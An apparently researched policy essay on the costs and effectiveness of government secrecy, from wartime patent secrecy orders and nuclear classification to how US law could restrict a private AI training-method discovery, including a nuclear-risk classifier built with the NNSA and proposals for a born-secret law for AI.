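Officials impose secrecy to delay foreign rivals, but it can also slow research at home and alert outsiders that a subject is important. The best statistical evidence comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about one in 25 patent applications. The economist Daniel Gross studied what happened to those inventions and the companies behind them in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022).

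### The wartime patent programme

Gross puts the total at about 11,200 orders. Officials from four agencies reviewed applications, and the Patent Office issued an order as soon as one of them recommended it. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war and whether the application could help the enemy. Among applications filed from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, the orders covered 45% of those on cryptography and 38% of those on radar. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted most of the remaining orders.

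Gross found archival records of 8,475 secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He compared these with other patents from the same field and year. As a check, he examined 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret much longer, so his results don't directly cover nuclear information.

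To test whether the secret inventions had leaked into print, Gross listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, such as "radar", and tracked how often they appeared in other patents and in books. Before 1945, use of the words from secret patents rose no faster than use of the other new words. In 1945 the words from secret patents suddenly became more common, and they remained so until at least 1955. Words from patents that reviewers had considered but not restricted showed no such jump.

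Gross concluded that the orders were fairly effective at keeping the inventions out of public view. But his method can't detect what enemy spies knew. The armed forces were also classifying their own work at the time, so the patent orders may not be the only reason the inventions stayed hidden.

The orders seem to have kept products off the market too. Gross searched five catalogues from Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The evidence comes from one company, and its customers may have found substitutes elsewhere.

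### Effects on later inventions

Patent owners moved away from fields where they had received secrecy orders. For every extra 10% of an owner's wartime applications in a field that were made secret, the owner was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field between 1946 and 1950. Among owners with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop was 6.7 points. The overall effect was still about 2.5 points in the late 1950s, long after most of the orders had ended.

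These owners may have stopped inventing in those fields, or kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large companies reacted less than small ones, and he would expect large companies to switch most readily from patents to trade secrets.

Gross also asked whether later inventors built on the secret work. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He therefore compared early and late secret patents, measuring each group against non-secret patents of the same age and field. Across all owners, the length of secrecy made no clear difference to whether later patents cited the invention.

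Among owners without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to comparable non-secret patents. Contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The gap came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then it faded. Secrecy apparently prevented some follow-up work but did not make people forget the inventions permanently.

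A result that appears only in a subgroup deserves some caution, but de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, found a larger effect in peacetime. They studied inventions from 1982 to 2000 that had been under secrecy orders and later became public. Because nobody can cite a secret patent, they looked at citations to the older patents that the secret inventions built on. They matched these with patents of the same age and field that had received the same number of citations before the secrecy orders began. If publishing an invention normally encourages more work in its line of research, the older patents should then have gained fewer citations than their matches.

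When secrecy lasted at least three years, the older patents gained 1.35 fewer citations during that time than the matched patents. This was 41% of the average for the whole sample, or about 36% of the average for the matched patents. A statistical model designed for count data gave a smaller reduction of 29%. Five years after the secret inventions became public, the shortfall had grown to 2.48 citations.

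Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect. The Patent Office didn't publish applications before granting a patent in those years, so these short orders didn't delay publication. Their lack of effect makes it more likely that secrecy caused the decline, rather than something else about the inventions that officials chose to restrict.

Some of the missing follow-up work may itself be secret, because companies in sensitive fields may avoid patents or receive secrecy orders of their own. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar decline in citations from organisations that did no research for the Defense Department. They left out foreign citations, so their estimate mainly reflects the loss to American research. Neither study measured how long secrecy delayed foreign rivals, though delaying them was the purpose of the orders.

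### Silence as a signal

In 1939 a group of physicists tried to keep their research secret, though no law required it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Nazi Germany could use uranium fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, to make a bomb. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard and his friends asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to withhold their results. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he reluctantly asked a journal to delay their papers.

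The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they might need published discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would stay silent, or that papers circulating privately in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

Physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later. By then, journals had already reported that a splitting uranium atom releases particles that might split other atoms. Physicists did withhold some later discoveries, including that reactors could make plutonium.

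But in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He inferred from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

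The influence of Flyorov's letter is hard to separate from that of other warnings. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that a British report on whether a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was advancing on the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after also receiving information about German work. He made it a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

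Flyorov noticed the gap because a whole subject had vanished from journals that used to cover it. One missing patent among thousands would be much harder to spot. A law that makes an entire field secret is therefore more likely to alert rivals than a secrecy order on a single invention, especially if researchers in the field have already begun to publish.

The bombing of Hiroshima was a much clearer signal, because it showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* calls it the first "declassification" of atomic energy information.

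### How much delay did nuclear secrecy buy?

A 1946 Senate report predicted that secrecy would give less protection each day. That August, the senior scientists who reviewed Manhattan Project documents for release told General Leslie Groves, the project's head, that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

The Soviet programme partly supports them. Holloway said that physicists in several countries had been pursuing the same research before the Americans decided to build a bomb. Two Soviet physicists had estimated how much material a bomb would need, using a method that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published in 1940. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should publish it.

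Holloway thought Soviet scientists could have continued without stolen information, though more slowly. If so, keeping the secrets from the spies would have given the United States some time. But the spies got them from people inside the British government and the Manhattan Project. A rule against private researchers publishing their own ideas would not have stopped those leaks.

A shortage of uranium was another obstacle. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where to get enough for the project. Soviet scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, said this saved a year in building their first reactor. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or searching for uranium.

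In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much protection secrecy about weapon design provided. For its Nth Country Experiment, it asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. They began in 1964 and completed a credible design after about three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents. A veteran weapon designer later told them the design would have worked.

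The experiment suggests that, by then, secrecy about basic weapon design could not have delayed a capable government for long. However, the design was only on paper, and obtaining nuclear material remained the greatest barrier to building a bomb. The participants were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, had technical support from the laboratory, and knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb design without a test explosion.

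James Frank, a Livermore weapon designer who helped present the results to officials, said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but the understanding behind them was much harder to transfer. He rejected the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could fit on a few pieces of paper. Weapon designers also rely on practical skills they learn by working with experienced colleagues.

The laboratory let the participants communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because it worried that someone might unintentionally give away an answer through a facial expression. The participants' design was born secret even though they had used only public sources. When the Department of Energy released parts of the reports, it withheld the list of public works the participants had read.

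Even critics of nuclear secrecy accept that some of it is useful. DeVolpi and colleagues, who helped the defence in the *Progressive* case, wrote that secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous technologies. The National Security Archive is appealing against some of the department's deletions, but agrees that weapon designs deserve special protection.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. If secrecy keeps a new radar from an enemy for two years, it may protect aircrews for half of a four-year war. A two-year delay in peacetime may achieve much less, unless governments use the time to negotiate controls or develop a defence.

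In November 1945 a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised Groves on this trade-off. They saw good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But they thought such control would weaken the United States "disastrously" perhaps 20 years later, because open science would eventually benefit its security and welfare most.

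### The cost to nuclear research at home

The scientists who reviewed documents in 1946 thought hiding facts of nature for even a year or two was bad for the country. In the 1950s, witnesses testified that secrecy was slowing reactor research and training. The 1954 Act eased the problem by giving companies access to some restricted data.

Nobody has measured this loss the way economists have measured the effects of patent secrecy. The government controlled the whole field, so there was no open American reactor programme to compare with the secret one. The patent studies make the witnesses' complaint more plausible, but they can't show how long secrecy delayed reactor research.

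DeVolpi and colleagues emphasised the political harm of secrecy, which they thought had mainly kept Americans out of the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers warned against developing the bomb, in a report that stayed secret until 1974. Defenders of secrecy feared that a public debate would alert Soviet scientists to the possibility of such a weapon, but those scientists recognised it independently. DeVolpi and colleagues suggested that open debate might have delayed the bomb or led to an international ban, although that is impossible to test.

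### Secrets that held

Historians know about Flyorov's inference and the Soviet spies because those secrets came out. If a foreign programme failed because it never learned a crucial fact, its scientists might not know what they had missed. The historical record therefore probably makes secrecy look less effective than it was.

The patent studies have a similar gap because they cover only inventions that later became public. Gross found two wartime cryptography applications that had stayed secret until 2000, and thousands of newer orders are still in force. Outsiders can't count how many of those orders, if any, are protecting the United States from a serious threat, or how many are suppressing inventions that would have been useful to American companies or hospitals.

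Even after an idea becomes public, it can be hard to find out whether a rival used it. There is no public evidence that Howard Morland's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb helped any weapons programme. But a government that had learned from it would have had good reason to hide it, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

The Argonne physicists predicted before the article appeared that it would do little harm. They later added that hydrogen bombs would have no military value for most small countries, because ordinary atomic bombs were already destructive enough. If they were right, few governments had both the means and the motive to use the article.

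Even if some government did learn from Morland's article, the injunction delayed that help by only about half a year.

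## Can existing law reach an AI algorithm discovery?

Suppose a researcher at a private American company finds a way to train AI models with a hundredth of the usual computation, so that a model that used to take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train now takes 10²⁴. The method is an equation, a page of code and some notes on how to make it work. The company paid for the work itself, and the researcher has never had access to government secrets.

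Officials hear about the discovery and want to keep it from foreign rivals. What they can do depends on which of these things has happened:

- (a) She posts the method online.
- (b) The company keeps it as a trade secret.
- (c) The company applies for an American patent.
- (d) The company applies for a patent only in another country.
- (e) She made the discovery under a federal contract.
- (f) She explains the unpublished method to a foreign colleague.

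*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law would treat new restrictions on AI. Mark and Scher found that no agency has standing authority to classify AI research, and that Congress would have to create it. They are right that no agency has a general power, but officials have narrower powers in cases (c) to (f).

### Is the method Restricted Data?

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover a general training method in any of the six cases, because its coverage depends on what the information is about, not on what anyone does with it. Such a method does not concern nuclear weapons, special nuclear material or nuclear energy, and would work just as well for a model that translates Portuguese or reads X-rays.

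A government lawyer could reply that the word "concerning" in the Act's definition is broad enough to cover the method if a weapons laboratory could use it to simulate weapons with less computation. But that reading would also make faster computer chips and much of applied mathematics Restricted Data, although the DOE presumes that mathematics and engineering are unclassified.

Two Supreme Court decisions that Mark and Scher discuss make this argument even harder to sustain. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could regulate a matter of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Government lawyers in the 1960s could not agree that Congress had meant to cover private nuclear research, and the case that it meant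 to cover private AI research is much weaker.

The answer changes if someone adapts the method to a nuclear task. Suppose a colleague uses it to train a model that predicts how plutonium behaves inside an exploding warhead. Under federal regulations, officials presume that data on materials in those conditions is Restricted Data if it is principally useful only for designing and analysing weapons. They presume the same about details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material. The adapted code and the finished model could therefore be Restricted Data even if the company paid for all the work, although the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy would have to decide this in writing. The researcher could still publish the general method if she left out the nuclear example.

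### When a model's answer is a nuclear secret

A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because it might produce a nuclear weapon design that nobody at the company has seen. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that such a design could be Restricted Data even if the model had only combined public facts. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which Judge Warren accepted that a writer could assemble a secret from public sources.

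Zhang and Henderson also suggest that what counts as secret could depend on how a company releases a model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can filter what users see, so perhaps only the model's answers could be secret. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that training sets, anyone can run the model without the filters. They suggest that the weights, or the portion that holds the nuclear information, might then be secret from the moment training put the information there. Neither the company nor the DOE could easily separate out that portion, however, because a model usually spreads what it has learned across many weights.

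Zhang and Henderson overestimate the chance of liability when a model produces such information, which they consider high. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and prosecutors would still have to meet the Act's "reason to believe" test. Zhang and Henderson think AI companies' own public warnings about nuclear misuse could help prosecutors meet it. But a general warning about future models is weak evidence that a company knew what a particular model would produce for a particular user, and a company that tests and filters its models can point to those precautions.

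The government would have a better chance of getting an injunction against a company about to publish weights. It could argue, as it did against *The Progressive*, that nobody can undo the release.

So far, the best documented response has been cooperation. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude AI models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

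Secrecy made it hard to turn the results into a safeguard. Anthropic needed to know which conversations were dangerous, but a full explanation could have revealed classified information. Anthropic wrote that after a year of testing, the NNSA gave it a list of warning signs at a classification level Anthropic's staff could see. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. To protect users' privacy, it tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts and sent the results to the NNSA to check.

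The classifier caught 94.8% of the artificial queries about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations were harder to sort. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some discussions of current affairs, but a second tool, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 and was using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

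Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That may be true of details known only to weapon designers, but the Nth Country Experiment showed that public sources can be enough to produce a secret design.

The safeguard covers what users ask and what Claude answers, not how Anthropic trains its models. The Atomic Energy Act has the same limit. If the researcher's discovery made it affordable for a hundred more organisations to train powerful models, the Act could cover nuclear secrets that those models produced, but not the discovery itself.

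### Posting the method or keeping it secret

In case (a), officials have no power to stop the researcher from posting her method just because it is strategically important. The method is not Restricted Data, and she has filed no patent application that could be put under a secrecy order. Executive Order 13526 does not apply because the government does not own, commission or control the work. Once she has published the method, export controls do not cover it either.

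Her employer is a bigger obstacle. If she posts the method without permission, the company can sue her for disclosing a trade secret or breaking her contract. Prosecutors can also use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes some trade secret theft a federal crime and allows up to 15 years in prison when the thief means to benefit a foreign government. But these laws only protect secrets the owner wants to keep, so officials cannot use them to stop the company from publishing the method.

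In case (b), the company is already doing much of what officials want. But officials must first find out that the method exists, and a company has no general duty to report an important discovery.

Officials could try to demand the information under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to meet defence needs. In October 2023 Joe Biden used it to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mark and Scher note that nobody had challenged Biden's order in court before it was revoked, but think a similar one would carry a high risk of litigation. After this discovery, a model trained with only 10²⁴ operations could also match one that previously needed 10²⁶, yet fall well below the order's threshold.

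Even if the company had to report its method, the Defense Production Act would not clearly let officials make the method secret. Mark and Scher read the statute as a way for the government to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them. The Act might let officials put the government ahead of other customers at a company that rents out computing power, but it would not stop the researcher's employer from changing its mind and publishing, or stop a competitor that discovered the same method independently.

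### Can a company patent a training method?

Officials can use a secrecy order only if the company applies for a patent. Courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and a training method is largely mathematics, so it has been uncertain whether American law allows a patent on one.

The leading Patent Office decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, concerned a Google application for a method of training one model on a series of tasks. Models trained this way often lose the ability to do earlier tasks as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Google's method protected the earlier knowledge. The office's appeal board rejected the claims as an abstract idea. On 26 September 2025 a review panel reversed that part of the ruling in a decision issued by John Squires, the office's new director.

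Kim (2025) explained the decision to patent examiners that December in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*. The panel agreed that the claims contained a mathematical concept, but found that they applied it in a way that improved how the model worked. The benefits included lower storage use and a simpler system. By the same reasoning, the researcher could argue that a method using far less computation improves the technology.

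However, her application would have to give enough detail for a specialist to recognise the improvement, not just state that her method is a hundred times more efficient. The claims would also have to include the steps that produce the improvement, which are the part officials would most want to keep secret.

*Desjardins* did not settle the question. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the review panel left in place a separate ruling that Google's method was obvious. Courts are also free to disagree with the Patent Office. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) points to a stricter decision involving a company called Recentive. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held in that case that repeatedly training a model is part of the "very nature of machine learning" and not a technological improvement in itself. Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal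 Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer inventions.

A defence agency can obtain a secrecy order whether or not the invention is patentable, but the company can claim compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act only if it is. If the patent office decided that the method was an abstract idea, the company could be under a secrecy order with no right to compensation under the Act.

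### Inventions made with AI

Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), using an AI system to find the method does not prevent the researcher from getting a patent, but only a human being can be an inventor. The office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. It asks whether a person formed a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention, detailed enough that putting it into practice would take only ordinary skill.

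If a researcher worked out a training method and used AI to test it, she is the inventor. If she asked an AI system for a cheaper way to train models and it returned a complete answer, she may have contributed only a goal, which would not make her the inventor. The patent office would reject an application that named the AI system as the inventor. She could still file in her own name, because the office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, but a court might later hold the patent invalid.

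A discovery made almost entirely by AI is less likely to reach the patent office's security screeners, because the company has less reason to apply for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act does not have this gap because it covers "all data" on its subject, so a bomb design would be Restricted Data even if no human had conceived it.

### Would the company apply, and would officials notice?

Many companies have good reasons not to patent a training method. Competitors can read an application once the patent office publishes it. Barnes & Thornburg also asks how a patent owner would detect infringement. A competitor trains its models on its own computers, and the finished model may not show which method was used. Google's application shows that some companies file anyway, but a company whose method gives it a hundredfold advantage might prefer to keep the method secret.

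If the company does apply for a patent, a screener has to recognise that the method is important. The current screening list is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes AI. The Invention Secrecy Act does not limit officials to the list, and an application that describes a hundredfold saving would probably attract attention. But one that describes only a new way to adjust weights might not. The NSA overlooked the grant proposal that led to RSA for a similar reason.

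The published figures don't show whether any existing secrecy order covers AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the NSA sponsored two new orders in fiscal 2024, after none in the previous four years. NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, together sponsored five. The orders could cover AI methods, codes, sensors or something else.

Under a secrecy order, staff who already knew the method could probably keep using it, and the company could probably sell access to models trained with it, as long as customers could not learn how the method worked. Explaining the method to new engineers could require permission.

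In case (d), the company tries to avoid American screening by applying only in, say, Japan. If the researcher made the invention in the United States, the company still has to show it to the Patent Office to get a foreign filing licence, which officials can refuse. Losing American patent rights would mean little to a company that did not want an American patent, so the possible prison sentence is the stronger deterrent. If she made the invention in the company's London office, she would not need an American filing licence.

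### Research under a federal contract

Officials could classify the method under Executive Order 13526 only in case (e), because the government would have commissioned that research.

The Reagan administration decided in 1985 that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that agencies should classify it when they need to control it. A researcher could argue that a general improvement in AI training is basic research, which the executive order on classification exempts unless it clearly relates to national security. An agency that funded the work in order to build better military systems could answer that the connection is clear.

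A contract can restrict a researcher even if nobody classifies her work. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a project without approval, with an exception for fundamental research. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a company that wants to keep ownership of an invention made with federal research money has to report it to the agency and apply for a patent. The agency then knows about the method, and can use the easier "might" test for a secrecy order because the government has rights in it.

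It is not always obvious which work belongs to a government contract. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If the researcher's company developed her training method with its own money and later sold the military a model, the sale alone would not make the method government information. The method's status would be less clear if her team found it while adapting a model for the military and charged some of the time to the contract.

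After the Biden administration told national security agencies to make more use of private AI, EFF, a digital rights organisation, feared officials would argue that companies must keep their algorithms secret under penalty of law. The government could require this secrecy without a new law if a company agreed to it in its contract.

Officials could also offer the company a contract after the discovery, as they did with the laser fusion company KMS, or buy the method. The government would then own the method and could classify it. The company could refuse, but that would be harder if it depended on military sales. Neither approach would work once the method was public.

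### Telling a foreign colleague

Export controls matter most in case (f). The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with civilian as well as military uses. If the researcher explains controlled technology to a foreign national in her California office, the conversation counts as an export to that person's country. This rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

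The regulations do not cover published information, including anything on a public website. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are normally shared widely and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A university group preparing a paper can usually discuss its unpublished method with a foreign student. The company cannot use this exclusion for a method it plans to keep secret.

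Even so, she may not need a licence for the conversation. The Commerce Department mainly requires licences for technology on its control list, which has focused on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment rather than general training methods. If her method is not on the list, she can normally explain it to a colleague from France or India. She might need a licence if the colleague worked for a blacklisted organisation or in an embargoed country, or if she knew the method would be used in a weapons programme.

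The State Department's arms export rules are stricter. If she had developed the method specifically for a missile guidance system, she would generally need a licence to share the technical details with any foreign national.

Courts have let the government enforce export rules on software. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), which Mark and Scher cite, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charges stand. That case was about a program for a sensitive use, so it does little to settle whether the government could punish a researcher for explaining a general idea.

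In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for models whose weights were already public. That May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would not have covered the researcher's method anyway, because it controlled the weights, which are the numbers inside a finished model, and not the technique for finding them. Her method would also have let companies train equally capable models well below the threshold.

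The Commerce Department could try to add training methods to its control list without new legislation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In November 2018 the department named AI as a candidate, and in January 2020 it imposed a temporary control on certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

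If the department listed her method, the company might need licences for some of its own foreign researchers, which would make case (b) much more expensive. But published information would still be exempt, so the company could escape the rule by publishing the method. A control meant to keep the method from foreign rivals could therefore encourage the company to publish it. The department could try to narrow the exemption, but the Justice Department's 1984 opinion suggests that this would be unconstitutional.

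### Emergency powers and the 2026 accord

Mark and Scher suggest that emergency law might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. The main statute for threats from abroad is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests. Congress excluded from this power personal communications that transfer nothing of value, as well as most publications and other informational materials. The president might be able to use the Act to stop the company from selling its unpublished method to a Chinese competitor, but it would not be a sound basis for stopping the researcher from posting the method.

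The Communications Act of 1934 goes further in one respect by letting the president close or take over some communications facilities during a war or threat of war. Cutting off a network might delay her post, but it would severely disrupt everyone else who used the network and would not make her method secret.

Neither document that Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 appears to extend existing law to an AI algorithm discovery. One is an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The other is an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according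 to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked Trump to publish the framework. While it was unpublished, outsiders could not check whether reviewers asked companies about their training methods. A review could solve the government's first problem in case (b) by revealing that the method exists, but officials do not gain the power to silence a company just because it volunteers information.

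### The six cases compared

The table applies to a general method with no special connection to nuclear weapons or other arms. The order of events can also change the answer. If the company applies for a patent in January and publishes the method in February, a secrecy order issued in March is too late to stop publication.

| Case | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act | Executive Order 13526 | Export controls |
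|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Posts it online | Does not apply | Applies only if a secrecy order is already in force | Does not apply | Do not apply once the method is public |
| (b) Keeps it as a trade secret | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply unless the government acquires the method | Could limit sharing with foreign staff, especially if the method is on the control list |
| (c) Applies for an American patent | Does not apply | A defence agency can obtain a secrecy order if it concludes that publication would harm national security | Does not apply | Could limit sharing until the method is public |
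| (d) Applies only abroad | Does not apply | The Patent Office can refuse a foreign filing licence if she made the invention in the United States | Does not apply | Could limit sharing for purposes other than the patent application |
| (e) Found it under a federal contract | Does not apply | If there is a patent application and the government has rights in the invention, an agency needs to believe only that publication might cause harm | An official can classify the method if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security | Could limit sharing unless the work is fundamental research |
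| (f) Tells a foreign colleague | Does not apply | Applies only if a secrecy order is already in force | Does not apply unless she did the work for the government | Require a licence if the method is listed for that country, or if the recipient or intended use is restricted |

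## What would a born-secret law for AI algorithms require?

Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz say that American officials have already talked about making the mathematics of AI secret. They met senior White House staff in May 2024, and Andreessen described the meeting after that November's election, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said officials told him that the government had taken whole areas of physics out of public research during the Cold War and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI.

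Horowitz gave his version in February 2026, in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He said he had argued that restricting AI models means outlawing mathematics, because AI is mathematics. According to Horowitz, an official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still classified.

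In Horowitz's account, the official claimed a power but did not describe a plan to use it. Horowitz and Andreessen both opposed the Biden administration's approach to AI, and Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump. Their accounts agree, but they attended the meetings together, so neither account independently confirms the other.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, gave a partial reply in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and competition. After the host played a clip of Andreessen saying officials wanted only two or three large companies to develop AI, Buchanan answered that the administration had promoted competition. The clip did not include the remark about physics, so Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied it. He also cited a government report from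 about July 2024, which found no evidence yet to justify restricting models whose weights anyone can download. That finding fits poorly with a settled plan to classify the mathematics behind those models, and no such plan has become public.

In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to the resurfaced Andreessen clip, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks did not work for Biden, so his comment adds no evidence about what the officials said.

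### Did the government classify physics?

The claim about physics is partly right because some weapon physics is still classified. But officials released mathematics and most other physics in 1948, and physicists worked out the modern theory of fundamental particles in open journals over the following decades.

Horowitz wondered whether classification had hidden an idea that would have led to a breakthrough in fundamental physics, although he said he did not know what was still secret. Nobody can rule this out, but American law did not bind physicists in Europe, Japan or the Soviet Union, and they have not published such an idea either.

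He also argued that secrecy achieved nothing, because Soviet spies copied the bomb's trigger. But those leaks came from insiders, not private researchers.

Officials mainly restricted the physics of particular devices and materials. Modern AI is based on calculus, probability and linear algebra, which undergraduates study all over the world. Classifying that mathematics would go far beyond what the government did with physics and would be impossible in practice, so a law could only try to cover new methods.

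### Written proposals

Few people have proposed a born-secret law for AI algorithms in writing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the born-secret doctrine and the Invention Secrecy Act among precedents worth studying for protecting AI methods. Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying AI research, but say they do not specifically endorse making such classification a priority.

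The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the born-secret rule as a precedent for restricting research. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research that could greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the treaty and the legal study, so they are weak evidence of wide support.

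The treaty would forbid some research altogether, which goes further than the Atomic Energy Act's main restriction on sharing nuclear information. A ban on sharing might keep a method from a foreign rival, but the American company that found it could still use it to build a more powerful model. Scher and his co-authors consider that model dangerous whoever builds it, so secrecy alone would not solve the problem they describe.

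Officials have begun to restrict AI by other means. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, according to *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка* (Antipov, 2026). One of them, Fable 5, returned on 1 July. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, compared such models to nuclear weapons.

That order concerned finished models, but in the autumn the NSA turned to research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause, and all three did, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).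 It adds that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted work on codes, and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

The NSA is concerned about AI that breaks codes, not better ways to train AI. But this is the closest officials are known to have come to controlling private discoveries made with AI.

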